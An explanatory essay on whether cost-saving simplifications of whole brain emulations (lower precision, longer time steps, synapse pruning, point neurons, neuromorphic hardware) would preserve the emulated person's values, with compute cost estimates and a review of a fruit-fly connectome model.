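# Whether Cheaper, Simplified Brain Emulations Would Still Have Human Values

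## What a brain emulation is and why it is expected to keep human values

Whole brain emulation, also called "uploading", is the proposed copying of a particular brain into software, as a computer model detailed enough to behave as that person would. Neuroscientists want such models to study perception and memory, and doctors could test treatments on them. For AI safety, the appeal is that an emulation would already have a person's goals, whereas the developers of an ordinary AI system have to instil goals through training and can't be sure what they have instilled. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes the hope as software intelligence that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". This claimed benefit over trained AI is the alignment advantage of emulations.

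A faithful copy of a human brain would need an enormous amount of computing, which gives whoever runs it a reason to simplify it. A simplified emulation leaves out, approximates or replaces parts of the model to reduce the computing it needs. Whether it keeps the person's values depends on how the faithful copy got them.

### From a brain to a running copy

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the roadmap that followed a 2007 workshop in Oxford, divides brain emulation into scanning a brain, turning the scan into a model, and running the model. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how each step now works.

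With present methods, scanning a brain in the necessary detail destroys it. Technicians preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick, and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, the complete map of which neurons connect to which. Electron microscopy shows shapes but very little chemistry, so the images don't show which receptors sit at a synapse (the junction between two neurons). Those receptors help determine how strong the connection is. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve synapses, keeps more of the chemistry.

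The modeller then writes equations for every neuron and synapse. A neuron may be modelled as a single unit that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, or in more detail with equations for its ion channels. A synapse may have a fixed strength or one that changes with use. In a small animal, researchers can record many of the neurons while the animal is alive and tune the equations' free parameters until the model reproduces the recordings. They mostly can't do this in a human brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect single-cell recording in large brains to stay sparse for the foreseeable future. The modeller will therefore have to infer how most of the neurons behave from how they look. Finally, the model needs a body, at least a simulated one, to supply it with sights, sounds and hormones and to turn its output into speech or movement.

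This procedure doesn't require understanding the brain as a whole. Sandberg and Bostrom stress that a database of low-level parts, plus the local rules for how they change from moment to moment, would be enough in principle, and the thinking would emerge from the parts. This is attractive for AI safety because nobody has to write down what a good person wants. It also makes simplifying the emulation risky, because a team that never had to find out where in the brain the values are doesn't know which parts it can remove without affecting those values.

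Every emulation leaves out some detail. Sandberg and Bostrom's case for emulation depends on what they call scale separation, meaning that above some size, what happens in the brain no longer depends on the fine detail below, much as a computer's logic doesn't depend on the exact currents in its chips. They conclude that emulation is infeasible if brains have no such cut-off. In an informal poll at the workshop, most people placed the cut-off somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. Two were more optimistic, and two thought that early emulations might have to represent protein complexes. The question is still open, and the cut-off for a person's values may not be the same as the one for walking or seeing.

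### Emulation and simulation

An emulation reproduces a brain's behaviour by reproducing its internal causes at a chosen level of detail. A simulation matches the outputs without necessarily reproducing the processes behind them. Sandberg and Bostrom make the difference exact. Let the brain be a state $x$ that changes under a rule $f$, given inputs $I$, and yields outputs $O$ through a function $g$:

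$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

A model with state $X$, rule $F$ and output function $G$ simulates the brain if its outputs stay within some tolerance of the brain's when both start in nearly the same state and receive the same inputs. It is an emulation if $F$ is also the same as the brain's rule $f$, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

No brain model could pass a test that required it to match the original's behavior exactly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial difference between the model and the brain would grow until they behaved differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, on which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy may then do something the original didn't do, as long as the original might have done it. This is the sensible test for values anyway, since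 people don't always decide the same hard case the same way.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could closely imitate the writer's style and opinions, but a diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it, and many different minds could have produced the same pages. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the language model will most likely invent a plausible one, while a true emulation would find the memory or report that it has none. For a moral choice that the diarist never wrote about, the language model has to extrapolate from the text, while the emulation would decide by the same process the diarist would have used.

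It can be hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a simulation faithfully copies a brain. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems drew wide attention with a video of a virtual fruit fly that walks towards food, stops to groom itself and then eats. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a model of about 140,000 neurons from a fly connectome steers the body through a handful of output neurons, while separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. Two weeks later a team led by the biologist Bing Wen Brunton posted a response. They had connected a simulated fly body to a network based on a worm's connectome and used reinforcement learning to make it walk too. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga doubts that Eon's fly is any more accurate than one with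 a random network for a brain, and Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, grants that it is not a full copy of a fly. If a network based on a worm's connectome can make a simulated fly move convincingly, then decent behaviour is, on its own, weak evidence that a copy of a decent person has that person's values.

### How good a copy has to be

Sandberg and Bostrom set out a ladder of success levels.

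| Level | Name | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of all objects at one size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a brain |
| 2 | Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined into a map of one brain's low-level objects |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | Basic activity typical of the species, such as sleeping and waking states |
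| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | The full range of the species' behaviour and learning |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity closer to the original brain's than to any other brain's; most memories and skills retained |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | Ability to fill a social role such as a normal human job; at the limit, acquaintances can't tell copy from original |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original's |
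| 6c | Personal identity emulation | The copy is a continuation of the original person |

No level specifically tests whether a copy keeps the original person's values. Level 5 comes closest, but it only requires the copy to resemble that person more than it resembles anyone else. A copy of a generous woman could pass even if it were noticeably colder than she was. Level 6a is the one an employer would care about, but a copy might do a job well for years without its values ever coming into question. Sandberg and Bostrom say that it isn't obvious how the three top levels relate to one another or to levels 4 and 5.

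The 2025 report instead addresses what a model must contain to count as an emulation. It rates models on seven features, each on a scale from "pure simulation" to "minimal brain emulation".

| Feature | Pure simulation | Steps between | Minimal brain emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Random or artificial | Statistical rules drawn from biology | Accurate, complete connectome |
| Neurons covered | A small circuit | A brain area, then roughly the whole brain | Roughly the whole body |
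| Cell types | One | Excitatory and inhibitory, then some subclasses | Diverse, possibly including non-neuronal cells |
| Plasticity (how experience changes connections) | None | Short-term only, then more extensive | Full, with connections growing and disappearing |
| Neuron model | None given | Artificial network units, then point neurons (one unit per cell) | Compartment neurons (several connected segments per cell) |
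| Neuromodulation (chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits behave) | None | One system, then several | Interacting systems with feedback |
| Time resolution | None, or only "before" and "after" | Slower than spikes, then on the scale of spikes | Microseconds or faster |

This minimum is demanding. Eon's fly has point neurons and largely lacks plasticity and hormonal changes. Many ways to save computation mean moving left somewhere in the table, so a number of simplified emulations wouldn't count as emulations by this standard. They still might by the 2008 definition, under which the modeller chooses the level of detail.

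Meeting this standard also does not show that a model is accurate, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out. A model could have every feature in the right-hand column and still have the wrong numbers throughout. Its accuracy is measured by fidelity, which is how closely the emulation matches the original brain in internal activity and the person in behaviour. Fidelity comes in degrees and can be higher in one respect than in another. Their report does not address whether personality would survive the process.

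As of late 2026, nobody has a faithful emulation of any animal. Models of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, reproduce basic behaviours in a simulated body. Complete wiring diagrams exist for the fruit fly. The latest, described in Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* in September 2026, covers a male's whole central nervous system, which has 166,000 neurons according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. In the mouse, the largest dense reconstruction in the 2025 report is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. A human sample of about the same size exists, but experts had fully checked only 104 of its neurons. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, one of whose scientists co-wrote the report, estimated that emulating the fly and the larval zebrafish would take three to eight years, and emulating a human probably a few decades.

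Simulating a brain is easier than emulating one. Neuroscientists already build "digital twins", networks that learn from recordings to predict how neurons will respond. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) projects that about three hours of recording would let such a model capture 80% of the predictable variation in how a neuron in a macaque's primary visual cortex responds to natural images, if the test images resemble the training ones. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new data. However well such a model predicts, it is closer to a record of the brain's activity than to the brain itself.

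### The safety argument, premise by premise

The claim that an emulation would have human values by construction is really four claims:

1. The person scanned has acceptable values.
2. The copy has those values when it starts to run.
3. They last for as long as it runs.
4. They hold up in a life unlike any that a human being has led.

The advantage exists only if all of them hold. If each has a 90% chance and they are independent, the chance that all hold is about 66%.

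Simplifying an emulation does not affect the choice of whom to emulate, because that choice is made first. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites a proposal by Eth to emulate particularly moral people, and *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) argues for uploading a team of AI safety researchers at once, in case one emulation turns out badly. Under either proposal, as long as scanning destroys the brain, the choice is limited to people who have died or are willing to die.

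If cost-saving simplifications do any damage, most of them do it when the brain is copied. Deleting a connection or merging two segments of a neuron could change the person's values if those values depended on the lost detail.

A copy might also start out accurate and then change. Brains change with experience, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, treats the rules governing that change as the critical uncertainty in whole brain emulation. An emulation that uses a simplified version of those rules could pass every test in its first hour and still have different values a year later. This gradual change away from the original's values is called value drift, and it is the main way simplification threatens the third premise.

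The last premise is doubtful even for a perfect copy. *AGI Safety Literature Review* warns that an emulation may be less moral than the original because its surroundings and abilities are so different. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also questions whether human motives would last in a "weird, alien digital environment". Simplifying the emulation adds to the doubt. A copy that needs less computing power can be run in great numbers, and perhaps very fast, which makes its life stranger still. And an approximation that engineers have tuned on ordinary situations may fail in situations that no human has been in.

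### Would a perfect copy be safer than trained AI?

If a perfect emulation were no safer than a trained model, simplifying it would lose little safety. The LessWrong memo comes close to that view, concluding that the "safety case is weak". It argues that people are not obviously trustworthy, and that it is less obvious still that a copied person would remain so in extreme circumstances. Researchers can see much more of what happens inside language models, and by the time emulations exist they will have put far more work into designing, aligning and testing them. It adds that even small changes in brain chemistry alter personality, and making an emulation superhuman would be a bigger intervention than any drug. To learn what humans value, the memo recommends asking living humans, or the language models that have read nearly everything humans wrote, rather than studying a copy. It also expects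 emulations to arrive only after human-level AI, too late for many of the decisions they might have improved.

The point about human character seems right, and supporters mostly concede it. 80,000 Hours, for example, says that people can be selfish and cruel. Supporters answer that how emulations compare with other advanced AI matters more than whether they meet an absolute standard. With many kinds of advanced AI, it is unclear what goals the system has, or whether it has any. An emulation can at least be strongly presumed to have human goals, and societies have long practice in containing the danger of human selfishness. *AGI Safety Literature Review* adds that technical work on AI may or may not ever yield mathematical guarantees that deserve more confidence than a brain emulation would. Trained models have changed a great deal since that review appeared in 2018, but the memo still offers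 better visibility and more testing rather than such guarantees.

80,000 Hours suggests that emulations could be easier to understand than other AI because we have so much experience of human minds. In the memo, understanding means knowing the mechanism. An emulation's makers could read every variable of its state in computer memory, but they could have built it without learning what most of those variables do. They would know the emulation as they know a colleague, from experience of how people think and behave. Researchers' knowledge of language models is more about mechanism, though the mechanism still puzzles them.

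Testing an emulation's values raises a further, ethical difficulty. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical emulation called Emma, whose makers secretly place her in virtual situations where her values conflict with humanity's interests, to see what she does. Developers could run such tests on an emulation as easily as on a language model, but Emma is quite possibly conscious, and her makers are deceiving her. Anyone who thinks of an emulation as a person therefore has a reason to test it less, which would leave them knowing less about its values.

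On balance, the memo shows that the advantage is smaller than "aligned by construction" suggests, but not that there is none. The remaining advantage is that we know roughly what people want, how they go wrong and how to read them. This knowledge applies only while the copy still has a human psychology. A simplified emulation could lose that psychology and still be as hard to inspect as before.

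## What it costs to run an emulation, and savings that leave the model intact

Nobody knows how much detail a faithful emulation needs, so nobody can put a single price on running one. As Zanichelli and colleagues note, the estimates in the 2008 roadmap ran from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on the level of detail. They instead work out what it would take to run two specific models. The simpler one has point neurons and very simple synapses. The other, which they call moderately complex, divides each neuron into five compartments with equations for its ion channels, and its synapses weaken with use and then recover. Even this model omits neuromodulation and all long-term learning, and a realistic one might need hundreds of compartments per neuron. It is still the best worked example there is, and the 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition bases its price estimate on it.

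### The bill for one emulation

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. To run in real time, the model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, or 10,000 steps a second. Each step takes about 345 arithmetic operations per neuron and 8 per synapse:

$$\text{neurons: } 8.6\times10^{10}\times 345\times 10^{4}\approx 3.0\times10^{17}$$

$$\text{synapses: } 1.7\times10^{14}\times 8\times 10^{4}\approx 1.4\times10^{19}$$

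Running the emulation takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Each synapse needs little computation, but there are about 2,000 synapses per neuron, so they account for 98% of the operations.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* converts this into Nvidia H100s, AI chips released in 2022. An H100 can do 67 trillion ordinary operations a second, so the arithmetic alone would occupy about 209,000 of them. Nvidia advertises much higher speeds, but those depend on circuits that multiply dense blocks of numbers, and the brain's wiring is too sparse and irregular for an emulation to use them. Zanichelli and colleagues overlook this when they put a human emulation within reach of xAI's Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Without those circuits, Colossus reaches less than half the required rate.

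Reading data from memory would take more chips than the arithmetic. If the state of each synapse takes 16 bytes, all the synapses together need 2.7 petabytes (2.7 million gigabytes), which would fill the fast memory of 34,000 H100s. A program that updates every synapse at every step has to read all of that 10,000 times a second. At 3 terabytes a second per chip, the reading would take nine million chips, or 900,000 if a good data layout cut the traffic tenfold.

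Hardware progress has made this imbalance worse. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak arithmetic speed has tripled every two years, while memory speed has grown 1.6 times and the speed of links between chips 1.4 times in the same period. The supercomputer El Capitan has about 42,400 times the processing power of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004, but only 540 times its memory. El Capitan's 5.4 petabytes would just about hold a human emulation.

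The memo then adds long-term learning, which roughly doubles both the arithmetic and the memory. It also switches to event-driven updating, which updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, and stores most numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. The table shows how many H100s each part of the job would need before and after the last two changes.

| What limits the machine | Every synapse at every step, 32-bit | Event-driven, 16-bit |
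|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | About 450,000 | About 5,000 |
| Room in memory | About 60,000 | About 40,000 |
| Reading and writing memory | About a million | No longer the limit |

The arithmetic required falls almost a hundredfold, but the memory required falls by only a third, because a synapse takes up the same space whether or not it is active. The emulation therefore needs about 40,000 chips. At the memo's rate of $2 per chip-hour, that costs $80,000 an hour, or some $700 million a year, which is far more than anyone would pay the living person. The memo's lower figures, down to $20,000 an hour, all depend on developers also deleting many of the synapses, which changes the brain being modelled.

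Rental prices have since risen. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) also gives a median advertised rate of $3.53 for mid-October. At those two rates, an emulation would cost about $110,000 or $141,000 an hour. Newer chips have more memory, up to 192 gigabytes on Nvidia's B200 and 288 on its B300 compared with 80 on the H100, so an emulation would need fewer of them. But they also rent for more, at $9.52 and $10.85 an hour according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). That is about 5.0 and 3.8 cents an hour per gigabyte, compared with 3.4 cents for an H100 at the transaction price. The comparison is rough because the price measures differ, but it doesn't suggest that newer chips have made memory cheaper.

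No one has run anything like the moderately complex model at human scale. Lu and colleagues' simulation, the nearest attempt that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, had 86 billion point neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, with connections inferred from brain imaging. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs). An earlier model of the cerebellum alone ran 578 times slower than real time on 82,944 nodes of Japan's K computer. Software is part of the problem. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) reports that no earlier GPU program for networks of point neurons had scaled to a whole cluster with the accuracy neuroscientists need.

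### Computing a synapse only when a spike arrives

Cortical neurons fire one to five times a second on average. At 10,000 steps a second, well over 99.9% of synapse updates only let the trace of the last spike fade slightly.

Event-driven updating skips them. In this model, the variables of a synapse relax exponentially between spikes. The program can store a variable's distance from its resting value, $s$, just after a spike at time $t_0$, and do nothing until the next spike at time $t$. Then it calculates

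$$s(t)=s(t_0)\,e^{-(t-t_0)/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ sets how fast the trace fades. This is the exact solution of the synapse's equation, whereas thousands of small steps only approximate it. So the cheaper method is also the more accurate one, and there is no reason to expect it to affect anybody's values.

One such calculation takes about 100 operations, so a synapse that receives one spike a second needs about 100 operations a second instead of 80,000. The reduction for the whole model is smaller, about 44-fold, because the neurons still need their 3 × 10¹⁷ operations. The memo assumes a 10- to 50-fold reduction to allow for the work of passing spikes between chips, which nobody has measured for event-driven updating at this scale.

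Neurons are harder to skip because the ion-channel equations have no simple solution that would let a program jump ahead to the next event. Even with simpler neurons, skipping may save little, because a neuron with thousands of inputs receives spikes almost constantly. *Continuous Spike Times in Exact Discrete-Time Simulations* (2007) describes a network of 100,000 neurons in which updating each neuron at every incoming spike takes a billion updates a second, the same number as updating it every tenth of a millisecond.

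The method is also hard to apply to some models of learning. If a synapse's strength changes in response to the calcium inside it, the program has to track the calcium continuously. The memo proposes updating the calcium level 100 times a second instead of 10,000, which is reasonable but no longer exact.

The estimate for memory traffic is less certain than it appears in the table. Even at one spike a second per neuron, the synapses generate about 11 petabytes of reads and writes a second. These are scattered across memory, and chips reach only 10 to 30% of their top memory speed on scattered data, so the traffic would require between 12,000 and 36,000 H100s. At three spikes a second, the memo's more conservative average, it could require more chips than storage does.

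### Fewer digits and longer steps

Storage determines how many machines an emulation needs, so an obvious way to cut costs is to use fewer bits for each synapse. Scientific computing normally uses 64 bits per number. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) reports that some neural models use only 8 bits, or even one.

The 16-bit numbers in the $80,000 estimate are precise to about three decimal digits. That is enough for a signal that fades within a fraction of a second, because the rounding error fades with it. But learning adds up many tiny changes, and rounding can erase them. Just above 1, 16-bit numbers are about 0.001 apart, so if an experience strengthens a connection of strength 1 by 0.0001, the computer rounds the result back to 1. After a thousand such experiences, the connection should be 10% stronger, but it is unchanged.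 An emulation with this fault would behave normally at first but would be unusually hard to influence through gentle, repeated experience.

Engineers can avoid this by keeping the learning variables at 32 bits, which the memo expects would raise the memory from 3.5 to about 4.5 petabytes, the capacity of some 56,000 H100s. They can also round up or down at random, with odds that make the result right on average. The first remedy loses much of the memory saving and the second takes extra computation at every change, so a developer in a hurry has some reason to skip both.

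Lengthening the time step is a less promising way to save. It reduces only arithmetic, which after event-driven updating needs an eighth as many chips as storage does. The 0.1-millisecond steps assumed in the cost estimate may also be too long already. *Simulation of Large Scale Neural Models With Event-Driven Connectivity Generation* tested a detailed model of a neuron from the striatum, a region deep in the brain. The shape of the neuron's spike was wrong at steps of 0.05 milliseconds and began to be accurate at 0.03, and the paper's simulations used 0.005. Better numerical methods work with longer steps, but if every neuron needed steps of 0.005 milliseconds, the neurons' arithmetic would grow twentyfold and need about as many chips as the memory.

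Long steps also create false synchrony. In the usual scheme, the program checks at the end of each step which neurons have crossed their firing threshold, and gives all of them the same spike time. Two neurons that cross it 0.08 milliseconds apart within the same step therefore fire together. Their spikes then reach other neurons together, which makes those neurons more likely to fire at the same moment.

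NEST, a widely used program for simulating networks of neurons, comes with a demonstration of the effect. In NEST's *Artificial synchrony in discrete-time simulations*, 128 identical neurons all excite one another for ten simulated seconds, once with spikes tied to the steps and once with precise spike times. The measure of synchrony is

$$\Sigma=\frac{\text{variance over time of the average voltage}}{\text{average of the single neurons' variances}}$$

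The synchrony measure equals 1 if all the voltages rise and fall together, and is close to 0 if they vary independently. The demonstration reproduces a 1998 result in which tying spikes to the time steps inflated synchrony, and finer steps or interpolated spike times reduced it. The demonstration's steps are about a third as long as those in the cost estimate. A network of only excitatory neurons is unusually prone to synchrony, and inhibition and noise would reduce some of it in a brain, so the size of the effect in an emulation is unknown. The effect matters for values because, under a common model of learning, connections strengthen when one neuron fires just before another. Neurons that fire together by mistake would then alter connections that experience would not have changed.

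The remedy is to calculate when, within the step, each neuron crossed its threshold, and to send that time along with the spike. Hanuschkin and colleagues published a general method of this kind in 2010. NEST's *Questions and answers about precise neurons* reports that in a network of about 10,000 neurons firing ten times a second, the method misses at most five spikes a second, or one in 20,000. The extra information is attached only to spikes, and there are few of those at any moment, so it takes up very little memory and a developer who accepted false synchrony would save almost none.

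### Neuromorphic hardware

Neuromorphic chips are event-driven by design, with circuits that work like neurons and compute mainly when spikes arrive. The largest system that Zanichelli and colleagues mention, Hala Point at Sandia National Laboratories, has over 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Storing synapses is again the main requirement, since matching a human brain's neurons would take about 75 of these machines, while matching its synapses would take more than 1,300.

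Such hardware would leave the model intact only if it supports the model's neurons and time steps. A chip whose circuits implement point neurons can't run a compartment model directly, so the modeller would have to simplify the neurons first. Step length can also be a constraint. *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* tested the SpiNNaker machine partly at steps of 1 millisecond, because its designers mainly had that step in mind. In ordinary software, *EvtSNN* found that steps of 1 millisecond changed the firing pattern, while steps of 0.01 milliseconds came close to the event-driven result.

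Analogue chips, which represent a voltage in the brain by a voltage in the circuit, have other faults. Linssen and Koene list electrical noise, differences between components, unwanted nonlinear behaviour and interference between neighbouring parts. The noise might do no harm, because brains are noisy too. Differences between components are more worrying because they persist. If a circuit makes one synapse 5% too strong, that synapse stays too strong for as long as the emulation runs on that chip.

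This would also tie the emulation to its machine. Engineers can compensate for a chip's peculiarities by tuning the model to it, but then the tuned copy fits no other chip. Linssen and Koene expect rival companies to offer platforms with different compromises between fidelity and cost. An emulation in ordinary software could move between these platforms, but one tuned to a particular operator's analogue hardware would need retuning first, which could introduce new errors. Until it was retuned, that operator would control whether it ran.

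### Error smaller than the brain's own noise

Every saving so far, except event-driven updating of synapses, introduces some error. Under the noise test that Sandberg and Bostrom suggest, such an error is harmless if it is smaller than the brain's own noise.

Chaos rules out testing an emulation by exact match, because even a flawless one would fail when compared with itself on another machine. NEST's makers warn that two computers running the same network will soon produce completely different spikes if one stores numbers more precisely than the other, or even if they just add up the terms of an equation in a different order.

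We can compare the range of behaviour across many runs. Suppose that a woman, asked for money by a friend who has let her down before, would agree about seven times in ten, depending on small accidents of mood and attention. A good emulation of her, run many times from the same starting point with different noise, should also agree about seven times in ten. If a cheaper version agrees only four times in ten, it is less forgiving than she is, even though she might have made any one of those refusals herself.

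Nobody can rerun the woman, so the practical comparison is between the lower-compute emulation and the most precise one available. Single neurons are a good place to start. Many neuron models are not chaotic on their own, even if networks of them are, so an engineer can feed one neuron realistic input and measure how much the lower-compute calculation differs from the precise one.

The size of the error is not enough to go on, however. Its direction matters too. Suppose the brain's noise moves some quantity up or down by a typical amount $\sigma$ at each step, and the approximation adds a much smaller error $b$ that always points the same way. If nothing pulls the quantity back, then after $n$ steps

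$$\text{noise}\approx\sigma\sqrt{n},\qquad \text{one-sided error}=b\,n$$

The one-sided pushes add up faster than the random ones, which largely cancel. Their total effects are equal after $(\sigma/b)^2$ steps. If $b$ is 1% of $\sigma$, that takes 10,000 steps, or one second. After an hour, the total one-sided error is 60 times as large as the total random error.

A small one-sided error hardly matters in a neuron's voltage, because the voltage leaks back towards rest within tens of milliseconds and the error fades too. But the strength of a connection can last for years, so a small one-sided error in a learning rule could pass the noise test at every step and still add up until the emulation is well outside the original's range.

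The same thing happens across many neurons at once. The average activity of a million neurons with independent noise varies a thousand times less than the activity of a single neuron. If every neuron is off in the same direction by 1% of its noise, that error is ten times as large as the noise in the average. If moods or motives depend on the overall activity of large populations, errors too small to notice in a single cell could affect them. Linssen and Koene compare this to genetics, where hundreds of variants, each with a tiny effect, together make a real difference to intelligence.

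Rounding that discards small changes produces one-sided errors, as do fixed faults in analogue circuits. Tying spikes to the time step does too, because it pushes neurons towards firing together. NEST's developers sensibly hold that noise should be built into the model, where the scientist can choose its size and make sure it is random, rather than left to inaccurate arithmetic. They accept low precision as long as the broader measures of network activity stay the same, and recommend checking this against a more precise run.

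Existing benchmarks could miss the problem. Zanichelli and colleagues describe ZAPBench, which follows the idea of the noise test. A model receives 10 seconds of activity from the brain of a larval zebrafish and predicts the next 30 seconds for more than 70,000 neurons. The score is the average size of the errors, ignoring their direction, so a model that is slightly too low for every neuron can score better than one with larger errors that cancel out. Thirty seconds is also too short for slow changes in connections to show. Averaging the errors with their signs would expose many one-sided faults within seconds. A slow fault in learning would show only in a long run alongside a precise emulation, which would cost at least $80,000 an hour, or about $58 million a month.

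## Removing synapses and simplifying neurons

Even with event-driven updating and 16-bit numbers, an emulation would still need about 40,000 H100s to store its synapses. Developers could store fewer synapses by pruning the network, which means deleting connections, usually the weakest ones. The lowest cost estimates for a human emulation assume that developers could delete between 50% and 90% of its synapses.

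### Deleting the weakest synapses

For each synapse, the computer stores a strength, some variables for recent activity and learning, and the address of the neuron at the other end. Lower precision shortens the strength and the variables but not the address. Pruning a synapse removes the whole record, so memory use falls in proportion to the number of synapses pruned.

The unpruned model takes up 3.5 petabytes. To fit it on 20,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each, which hold 1.6 petabytes in total, a developer would have to delete 54% of the synapses. That would cut the hourly cost from $80,000 to $40,000. Fitting it on 10,000 chips would mean deleting 77% of the synapses and would cut the cost to $20,000. But nobody has shown that a biophysical model of a brain still behaves like that brain after losing even half of its synapses.

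The reason to think it might is that synapses differ enormously in strength, and a minority of strong ones do much of the work. Suppose that the logarithms of the strengths follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The weakest fraction $p$ of the synapses then holds this share of the total strength, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution:

$$\text{share}(p)=\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\sigma\right)$$

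If $\sigma=1$, an illustrative value, about two thirds of synapses have strengths within a factor of 2.7 of the median. Deleting the weakest half of a neuron's synapses then removes only 16% of its total input strength, but deleting the weakest 90% removes 61%.

A developer could compensate by strengthening the remaining synapses until each neuron receives as much input on average as before. But the neuron would then depend on fewer, stronger inputs, so its total input would fluctuate more. If all the inputs fire independently at the same rate, deleting half of the synapses increases the fluctuations by about 17%, and deleting 90% makes them 2.2 times as large. It is hard to argue that the larger error is smaller than the brain's own noise.

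Strengthening the remaining synapses also can't restore the information about which neurons the lost ones came from. Linssen and Koene discuss a similar problem in scanning. Reconstructions of a fruit fly larva's brain have missed some synapses, and since memories probably reside in the pattern of connections, such omissions in a human scan could erase or distort memories, much as amnesia does. Scanning errors affect both weak and strong synapses, though not necessarily evenly, whereas pruning removes only weak ones. If a woman's love for her children rests on strong connections and her concern for people she has barely met rests on weak ones, a pruned copy of her might still be devoted to her family but care less about strangers. Nobody knows whether the brain stores attachments this way, but if it does, interviewing her family would be a poor way to find the damage.

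### From compartments to points

A compartment neuron has a separate voltage for each segment, while a point neuron has a single voltage for the whole cell. Every input to a point neuron adds to or subtracts from that voltage, regardless of where the synapse is on the cell.

Reducing a neuron to a single point discards the effects of where its inputs arrive. In a real neuron, an input far out on a branch reaches the cell body later and weaker than one close by. Some branches also produce their own electrical surge when several inputs reach them together. Such a neuron might respond to inputs A and B, which share a branch, but not to A and C, which don't. A point neuron with equally strong inputs responds the same way to both pairs.

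The savings from simplifying neurons depend on how much detail a faithful emulation needs. The cost estimate assumes five compartments per neuron, in which case the neurons' arithmetic occupies only about 2,300 chips. Storage requires 40,000 chips anyway, so reducing the neurons to points would save almost nothing. If a faithful neuron needs 500 compartments and the arithmetic grows in proportion, the neurons would occupy about 230,000 chips, and simplifying them would become the largest saving available.

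Modellers have no agreed number of compartments to aim for. They often begin with thousands, taken from a scan of the cell, and merge them. Linssen and Koene report that the error grows gradually as compartments are merged, with no point at which the model clearly stops being good enough, and that the number modellers settle on depends on the inputs they use to test the model. In a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, Koene offered "strictly a hunch" that the timing and pattern of spikes would be enough in many places, but that some would need more detail, for example to distinguish types of receptor.

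### A fly brain made of identical neurons

The best test so far of very simple neurons in a whole brain comes from Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They modelled some 127,400 neurons of an adult fruit fly as points, all with the same properties. The neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit others. Each neuron $i$ has a voltage $v_i$ and an input $g_i$, which follow

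$$\frac{dv_i}{dt}=\frac{g_i-(v_i-V_{\text{rest}})}{T},\qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt}=-\frac{g_i}{\tau}$$

When a neuron fires, the input of each neuron it connects to jumps by an amount proportional to the number of synapses between them. A neuron fires when its voltage rises from −52 to −45 millivolts, and then resets. The team took every parameter from earlier work except the effect of a single synapse.

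They then activated neurons in the model and compared the results with living flies, in which they could switch on the same cells with light. In the largest test, they used the model to predict which of 106 types of neuron in the feeding area would make the fly extend its proboscis, the tube it eats with, when activated. The model picked out 11 types, and 10 of them did. Four of the 95 types it ruled out also did. The model was therefore right about 101 types (95%), but always predicting "no" would have been right about 92 (87%). A more telling result is that the model found 10 of the 14 types that caused extension. Of all 164 predictions that the team could check, 91% were right, or 84% excluding this test.

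Some of the model's successes were unlikely to be luck. It predicted that a group of taste neurons that researchers had linked to attraction would suppress feeding unless the sugar was strong, and experiments in real flies confirmed both parts of the prediction. The strengths of the connections also mattered. With the right strengths, activating the sugar-sensing neurons always set off a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis. When the team randomly shuffled the same strengths among the connections, this happened in only one of 100 simulations.

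The failures seem to come from what the model leaves out. Every neuron in it is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a neuron has no effect unless other input is already driving it. In a real fly, activating a type of neuron called Phantom extends the proboscis. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom silences a second neuron that normally inhibits a third, freeing the third to trigger the movement. In the model, the second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it does nothing. The model also missed the role of a neuron called Usnea, which seems to work partly through neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model doesn't include.

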